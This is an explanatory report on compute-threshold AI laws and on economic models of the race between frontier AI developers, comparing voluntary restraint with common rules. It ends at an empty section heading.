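# How strict, binding and predictable compute rules affect the race between frontier AI developers

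## What compute rules are and where they stand

Compute rules are laws and regulations that govern artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, meaning the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models and the chips that supply it. Most set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a model's developer takes on certain legal duties. Others restrict the sale of chips. Thresholds mainly affect frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

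Those companies are in a race, in the sense that arriving before a rival brings its own rewards, and a compute rule can change which strategies benefit a company. Developers can plan around a strict rule that holds for years and changes only with long notice. A weak rule, or one that everybody expects the next government to drop, may change nothing, and could even prompt developers to hurry while they can. There is little direct evidence on these effects. None of the main compute rules in the United States or the European Union (EU) caps the size of a training run or how fast a developer may advance, so nobody has yet seen how frontier developers respond to such a cap.

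### Compute, and why governments can regulate it

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into a task. Regulators measure the amount in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's rating in FLOP per second the car's speed. If a developer runs ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, together they perform 10^19 per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, in about twelve days, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 116 days.

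Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's numerical parameters using a very large amount of data, usually in one burst on a supercomputer. In inference, the finished model runs to answer a request. A single request uses far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers so many that inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did. The threshold laws count only training compute.

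Compute rules use training compute because it tracks, up to a point, what a model can do. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model makes fewer prediction errors, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and think the underlying improvement is smooth. A compute threshold is therefore a rough proxy for danger, and the law-journal article recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. It is practical as a filter because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards.

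Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller or government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or finished model can pass it on. It is also quantifiable, and very few suppliers make the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the number of suppliers with that in nuclear technology. Each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between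 one and three. Belfield suggests that governments could make access to large concentrations of the best chips conditional on compliance with safety regulation, which would give regulators some leverage before a model exists.

Of the four properties, quantifiability holds least well in practice. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). EU law also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*. Two honest engineers could therefore report different totals for the same model, and close to a threshold the difference would decide whether the law applied.

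Sastry and colleagues are themselves cautious about this approach. They warn that better algorithms and hardware, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and the diversion of chips could defeat it, and that it could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws began to fail or if developers learned to distribute training. Both papers describe an existing supply chain and discuss what a regulator could do with it, but neither tests a working system of control.

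### Strict, binding, predictable and enforced

A rule can be tough or weak in at least four separate ways, and it can be tough in one and weak in another. A limit on vehicle emissions illustrates this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average new car emits 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and that even without a limit manufacturers would cut this to 110 grams within ten years.

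Stringency is how far a rule moves a firm from what it would otherwise do. A limit of 60 grams in ten years' time is stringent, but a limit of 110 grams is not, however severe the statute's wording, because the manufacturers would get there anyway. A binding target is a limit or goal for future years that those subject to it cannot legally abandon. The 60-gram limit is binding if a statute fixes it, but not if the manufacturers merely announced it in a joint pledge.

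Predictability is how well a firm can foresee what the rule will require and when it will change. A published schedule that lowers the limit by six grams every year is highly predictable, which matters to a manufacturer because an engine takes years to design. Enforcement means finding out who has broken the rule, which in this example requires testing the cars, and penalizing them.

A rule can be strict, binding or predictable without being all three. In the case of car emissions, a joint pledge by manufacturers to meet a limit of 60 grams is strict, but any of them can abandon it. A statute that fixes the limit at 110 grams for the next decade is binding and predictable, but too lax to change anything. If parliament enacts the 60-gram limit but lets a minister reset it each spring, the limit is binding, but engineers can't predict what it will be for the cars they are designing now. And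 a strict statute with a ten-year schedule but no testing laboratory would mostly hurt the manufacturers who complied, because they would pay for cleaner engines while their competitors did not.

The same distinctions apply to compute rules with little change. A legal cap on training runs set at ten times the largest run anyone plans would be binding but not at all stringent. A severe cap that developers expected a court or a new president to strike down would be stringent this year but would give them little help in deciding where to build a data centre.

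### Why a race could lead a developer to cut safety corners

Two developers may each be close to releasing a model that would take the lead, and both may know that three more months of testing would catch some dangerous faults. If both test, they release in the same order as they would have without testing, and both models are safer. If only one tests, it releases second and loses some of the customers, investment and staff that go to the leader. If neither tests, neither falls behind. Each therefore has a reason to skip testing whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both test. A developer that skips testing for this reason is cutting safety corners, meaning that it spends less time, compute or money on safety than it would if its rivals matched its effort. A rule that made both wait would remove the disadvantage of waiting.

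The argument has limits, because a developer whose faulty model would ruin its own business has a selfish reason to test, and some customers will pay for reliability. The strength of the pressure to skimp on testing depends on how large the prize for arriving first is, how close the rivals are and who bears the damage from an accident. Formal models of the race cover these factors. The argument is based on incentives and does not show that any particular company has behaved this way.

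### The rules in force or about to start

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first real government compute threshold, according to the article on compute thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. No federal threshold has replaced the one Trump revoked, but three US states have since passed their own laws. The table lists these laws and the American export controls on chips, which are based on compute in a different way.

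| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training; further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
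| New York RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue triggers as California | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also follow a published framework and file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same compute and revenue triggers as California | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement, and later follow a published framework and pay for a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
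| US chip export controls | The performance of the chip and the country of destination | The exporter must obtain a licence before shipping | October 2022, with repeated revisions since |

At the end of December 2026, only the EU, Californian and export rules are in force. The New York and Illinois rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, so staying just under the threshold does not guarantee that a developer avoids the classification. The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the European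 threshold and one fifth of the American one.

The state laws share a template. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer tests for these risks, what it does about them, and how it secures the model against theft. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or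 on another reasonable schedule.

New York and Illinois repeat these definitions almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mainly adds a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this a first for a state AI law. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three statutes together form a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states.

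These rules are probably not very stringent for the biggest companies. California's legislature recorded in the statute that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law therefore requires more change from the less forthcoming developers, and it makes mandatory a practice that companies could previously have dropped.

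The rules are only partly predictable. The triggers are plain numbers and the start dates are known, but the thresholds and definitions can change. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for the Commission to amend the European thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as technology changes. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The statute helps predictability by requiring the department to consider whether a developer can work out before training begins that the law will cover it. State rules are also less certain because an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid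 Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### No rule yet limits the pace

None of the five limits how fast a frontier developer may advance. A company that meets its duties under the threshold laws may train a model ten or a hundred times larger than its last one as soon as it has the chips. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California chose this deliberately, starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology".

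The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar clause. The New York requirement creates a register of developers but does not limit how fast they develop models. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and contains nothing about training plans. The penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day plus any assessments owed.

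An earlier version of the New York bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act has no such prohibition, and even the earlier version would have governed only the release of models, not their training.

The safety frameworks come closest to slowing developers down. Because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, a promise in that document to hold back a model until certain safeguards were ready would be legally binding. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and it can later rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

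Export controls restrict where chips used for frontier training can go, and they can slow a developer that cannot get the chips it wants. They do not limit what a company with lawful access to chips may train, so they are not a common rule, meaning one limit that applies to every competing developer at once.

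## Identify what makes developers race

A common rule is worth imposing only if developers would otherwise move faster than they would collectively choose to, and what the rule should change depends on why they do. Researchers have mostly studied this with formal models in which each developer weighs the reward for reaching advanced AI early against the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, including itself. These models can show which incentives are enough to produce a race under stated assumptions, but not how strong those incentives are in real companies, because the main quantities are assumed rather than measured.

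### A game of speed against safety

Much of this work builds on a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the game. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

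A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is high even without hostility in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, since coming second there is worth little.

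Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The extra danger costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

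s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity lowers safety, and so do more teams, because each team is then less likely to win and has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. A high μ raises safety. It means that teams differ so much in capability that skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on Δ, the capability gap between the two strongest teams. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind would give it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability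 of disaster is 80%.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

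Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the table does not show that it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

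The game suggests that a compute rule's effect on the gap between developers matters. A rule that only evened out their compute could narrow the leader's margin and so reduce the leader's safety. A rule that stopped developers from arriving earlier by skipping safety work would remove their reason to skip it. Both are inferences from a very simple game, in which each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call it static for that reason and note that questions about observing a rival don't arise in it. The result on information is therefore a poor argument against checking whether developers obey a rule, especially since knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has kept to a limit.

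Of the quantities in the game, policy can change enmity most directly. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause", under which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profit. If firms valued the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half would halve the effective enmity. With two teams, that would move the risk from the first row of the table to the third.

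### More rivals, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure as a reason developers race. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

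Each firm can also expect to profit from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. In an example with invented numbers, three firms compete for a prize worth 60, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If all three race, the probability of catastrophe is 40%. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is (1/3 × 0.6 × 60) − (0.4 × 100), or −28. If one firm drops out and the probability falls to 38%, that firm has no chance of the prize but still faces most of the danger, so its expected payoff is −38. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all three would prefer that nobody raced, because their payoffs would then be zero.

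*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, the theory of when to make an irreversible investment. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as early as they can despite an expected loss. In its model, every firm bears the harm from a catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter any firm from deploying. Liability that falls on the firm responsible does deter early deployment, because a firm can avoid that liability by waiting.

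Other models differ on whether danger deters developers from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, endless racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high. The models differ because the effect of danger depends on how much a firm thinks its own restraint would reduce the risk it faces. Restraint makes a firm almost no safer if a rival would build the same system a few weeks later, but when the danger comes largely from the firm's own work, fear of catastrophe gives it a selfish reason to slow down.

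In the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Extra resources may improve safety in a market with few firms, which can then do safety work alongside capability work, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work. A cut in compute could therefore delay AGI and still make it more dangerous when it arrives. The critical number is theoretical, and a regulator cannot tell which side of it the industry is on just by counting companies.

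### The price of one more month

These models explain why developers might race but not how much faster they go than a common rule would allow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the difference. The paper models several developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its compute for safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

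Three things determine a developer's payoff. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Arriving later is worth less, discounted at a rate of r per month. A developer is also more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives before its rivals.

Gan measures danger as hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. Slowing down lowers cumulative hazard because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability. In Gan's baseline, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. But slowing down also adds to cumulative hazard because the developer spends more months running models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net fall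 in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. A V of 1% means that the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Now take N identical developers who are level with each other, and let one consider arriving a month later.

1. Only its own models become safer. They account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the industry's cumulative hazard falls by V/N.
2. The developer waits a month longer for everything it will earn, which costs it r.
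3. It becomes less likely to win the prize. In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is the base of natural logarithms and κ, the contest sensitivity, describes how much the market rewards arriving early. Starting from a probability of 1/N, a month's delay costs the developer about κ(N−1)/N² of its chance. As a proportion of everything it expects to hold, that is a loss of κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

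The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers arrive a month later. The industry's hazard then falls by the whole of V, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and each developer loses only the month's discounting. Together they accept the delay if

V ≥ r.

Gan's baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term of the racing condition is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. A racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay unless the value of that month is at least 8.25%, which is 33 times the 0.25% that the common rule requires.

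In the baseline, a month's delay is worth more when a larger share of compute goes into capability research. Developers under a common rule keep cutting that share until another month's delay would be worth only 0.25%, while racing developers stop cutting it far earlier. The table compares the results under two assumptions about full-speed risk, which is the probability of catastrophe when developers use half their compute for capability research.

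| Full-speed risk | Regime | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 75% | Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 25% | Racing | 1.7% | 50% | 18 months | 25% |
| 25% | Common rule | 0.25% | 0.72% | about 48 months | 3.8% |

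The figure of 48 months comes from putting a research share of 0.72% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

This common rule is severe, cutting capability research from half of a developer's compute to less than a hundredth, and in the 75% case to less than a thousandth. Developers still finish within six years because Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually amounts to a lot of computation. A milder rule achieves much less. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best one puts 7.7% of compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

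The gap between racing and the common rule has two causes. Developers compete for the prize, and a developer deciding alone can lower only its own part of the hazard. To separate these causes, Gan takes the case where the full-speed risk is 75% and replaces the contest with a lottery, so that speed no longer affects who wins. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan instead keeps the contest but makes each developer count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only another 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap, or 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%. The causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better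 odds of the prize. A policy that only shrank the prize would therefore close most of the gap if the danger is very high, but much less of it if the danger is moderate.

Adding developers makes each of them less willing to wait. With the prize and the market's sensitivity unchanged, the required value of a month is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The share of compute that goes to research rises from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%. These figures assume that each newcomer takes over part of a fixed total hazard. If each newcomer brings its own hazard instead, individual developers may devote less compute to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers. This result supports the conclusion of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors about fragmentation, without their assumption of a fixed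 pool of resources.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research improves everyone's models, so they all voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with the finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows only where its rival stands can still gain by passing it. In practice, developers would publish with delays and keep some research private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could also read what they publish.

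### Where the calibration fails

Most of the inputs to these results are judgments. Four come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group's scenario has three companies, a takeoff lasting 18 months at full speed, and a 75% probability of catastrophe. That probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of any real company's danger.

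Gan doesn't measure contest sensitivity (κ) either, but assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and works backwards to the κ that would make this their best choice. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption, and the large role of the contest follows mainly from it, as Gan acknowledges. In the 25% case, the racing condition requires only 1.7% a month, and subtracting the 0.75% leaves a κ of roughly 0.01. A year's head start would then multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the 75% case. Customers and the market for AI are the same in both cases, so κ differs only because the assumed danger does.

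No value of κ makes developers choose the assumed racing speed if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. With a shorter takeoff period, delay saves less hazard on balance because each month spent with a given model is more dangerous. With a lower full-speed risk, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed speed without any contest. Developers can still race in either case. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff period to 12 months, developers put everything they can into capability research.

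These limits exclude some ordinary opinions. Gan cites forecasts for the takeoff period with medians between 9 and 18 months, and the lower part of that range is too short for the calibration. The median probability of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10%, below the 11.8% limit. Gan answers that a risk conditional on a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. This is reasonable, but Gan does not say how much higher.

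The case for delay depends above all on safety research making progress during the extra months. If it made none, the value of an extra month would be negative at every speed, because delay would only lengthen the time people lived with dangerous models. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The calculation also omits the revenue developers earn in the meantime, the benefits customers lose by waiting, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Some of these factors favour a slower pace and others a faster one, so the common rule in the table, which would suit the developers jointly, may not be best for the public.

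The inequality is more robust than the months and percentages, which depend on the exact inputs. Nr + κ(N−1)π is greater than r as long as there are at least two developers and arriving early helps to win a prize. A regulator can therefore rely on the conclusion that rivals will refuse some delays that they would all accept together, but it would be a mistake to use the model to choose between delays of 30 and 51 months.

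### Evidence from games and from companies

Simulation games offer some evidence about how people behave under such incentives. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators saw in 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they commit to policy actions and divide up their research effort before they learn what the others have done, and they may keep some of it secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

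In games where all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Players in company roles urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves, in some cases until the end. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

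This is weak evidence about real companies. The game's designers gave the teams victory conditions and built the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The same three people helped to design the game, ran the sessions, interpreted the results and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rely heavily on memory. Players who took risks with safety had no real company to lose, and those who had spent hours reaching the last turn probably wanted to see how the game ended.

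The players' refusal to delay is still the most informative result. Many of them came from groups interested in AI risk, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. If concern about the danger were enough to make people wait, we would expect these players to have waited. Knowing about the risk didn't overcome the game's incentives, but the result doesn't show how strong the incentives are outside the game.

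Company leaders have described their position in terms that match the models. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements fit the claim that each company would wait if the others did. They are moderate evidence of how the two men see their situation but poor evidence of what their companies would do, because it is easy to support a pause that you don't expect to happen. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, since such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

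California's legislature found in SB 53 that companies' safety reporting was uneven, but this doesn't show that competition was the reason. A company may also report little because it wants to protect trade secrets or because nobody required more.

Shortened testing and hurried releases would be more direct evidence of racing, but they can have other explanations. A company that tests a new model for days after testing its predecessor for months may be cutting corners, but it may also have better testing tools, or the new model may differ little from the old one. A strong case would include a test plan from before the company decided to hurry, proof that a rival's move brought the release forward, and signs that staff knew which risks they had left unchecked. A former employee's account can supply part of this, though usually from one side of an internal dispute. Launches that companies postponed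 for safety reasons also count as evidence, because an investigator who looked only for hurried launches would conclude that developers were racing even if they weren't.

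## Decide whether voluntary restraint is enough

A government does not need a compute rule if developers will slow down without one. In 2026 the leaders of several developers said they wanted to slow down, and some companies paused part of their work for days or weeks. Formal models suggest that restraint can last without a law if the danger is high and each company can see what its rivals are doing. But the companies have not yet agreed on a slower pace, and competition law makes it risky for them to try.

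### When rivals would slow down without a rule

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a steady rate g, slower than full speed. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

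When firms pace themselves, they advance together along the threshold at speed g. If one is ahead, it eventually waits while the other catches up at full speed. Whether they pace themselves depends on how λ, the hazard above the threshold, compares with two cutoffs.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. When λ is below this amount, the firms value the extra growth more than safety, and permanent pacing cannot last.

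Suppose the rival will race whatever the leader does. A leader that slows to speed g gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since its rival does not slow in return. Slowing is worthwhile only if λ is above that higher figure. If it is, permanent racing cannot last, because the leader would rather slow down alone for a while than keep racing.

Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. The table applies the paper's formulas to a constant hazard, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of its examples. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's starting profit rate, and the units of time don't correspond to months or years.

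| Hazard above the threshold | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | What can last | Longest lag in seeing a rival's progress at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Only racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Only pacing | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn 16% more by pacing, yet they may still race. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead can wait for its rival to catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by never slowing. If the rival joins it in pacing, the leader earns about 0.37. Each firm therefore has to expect the other to follow before it has reason to pace. Public promises might help create that expectation, but the model doesn't cover how firms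 that are already racing would move to pacing.

The last column of the table covers hidden progress, where a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, after a lag of L. The firm can race while appearing to pace, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it cannot take that lead away. A long enough lag makes cheating profitable, and at a hazard of 0.6 even a short one does. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but racing also becomes possible again under the weaker stability test that the paper uses for hidden progress. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the lag.

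Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but it has to start before capabilities are far above the threshold. After that, the leader would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. The leader then does better by racing permanently, even at hazard levels where pacing would otherwise last.

The model makes voluntary restraint look easier to sustain by assuming that both firms know where the safety threshold is and that the threshold advances at the same rate whatever they spend on safety. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a company that honestly believed it was still below the threshold could look like a cheat to a more cautious rival and set off a race that neither wanted.

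### What one developer can achieve alone

A company that slows without waiting for anyone else gets a much smaller result in Gan's model. If one of the three developers cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level that a common rule would set, its two rivals go down only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas the common rule would bring it to about 6%. Restraint by one developer therefore achieves 27% of the possible reduction. Milder restraint does about as well in proportion:

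| Research share of the developer that slows | Research share its rivals choose | Catastrophe probability if it slows alone | Catastrophe probability if all adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of that benefit comes from the cautious developer's own models. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, Gan's formula would still give a probability of about 61%, because each developer accounts for a third of the danger in the model. Rivals also may not slow down at all. When the commercial prize is small compared with the rest of a developer's business, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up.

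A joint pledge to keep to the common rule's pace would also fail in this game. At that pace, another month's delay is worth far less than a racing developer would need to justify waiting, so every signatory would gain by speeding up again.

The two models disagree about pledges because developers in Gan's model choose only once, so none can respond to a broken promise by racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of that response can sustain an agreement. Real companies can respond to each other, but only to what they see. Gan's 27% is best taken as an illustration of what a company achieves if few follow its example, and it depends on the same assumed inputs as the rest of the calibration.

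Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that other companies do follow a good example, and he calls this strategy a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. A company could set a good example from second place. Amodei's account is also one executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that help with hiring, whereas a rival would sacrifice far more by giving up a lead than by copying a safety practice.

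### The pauses of 2026

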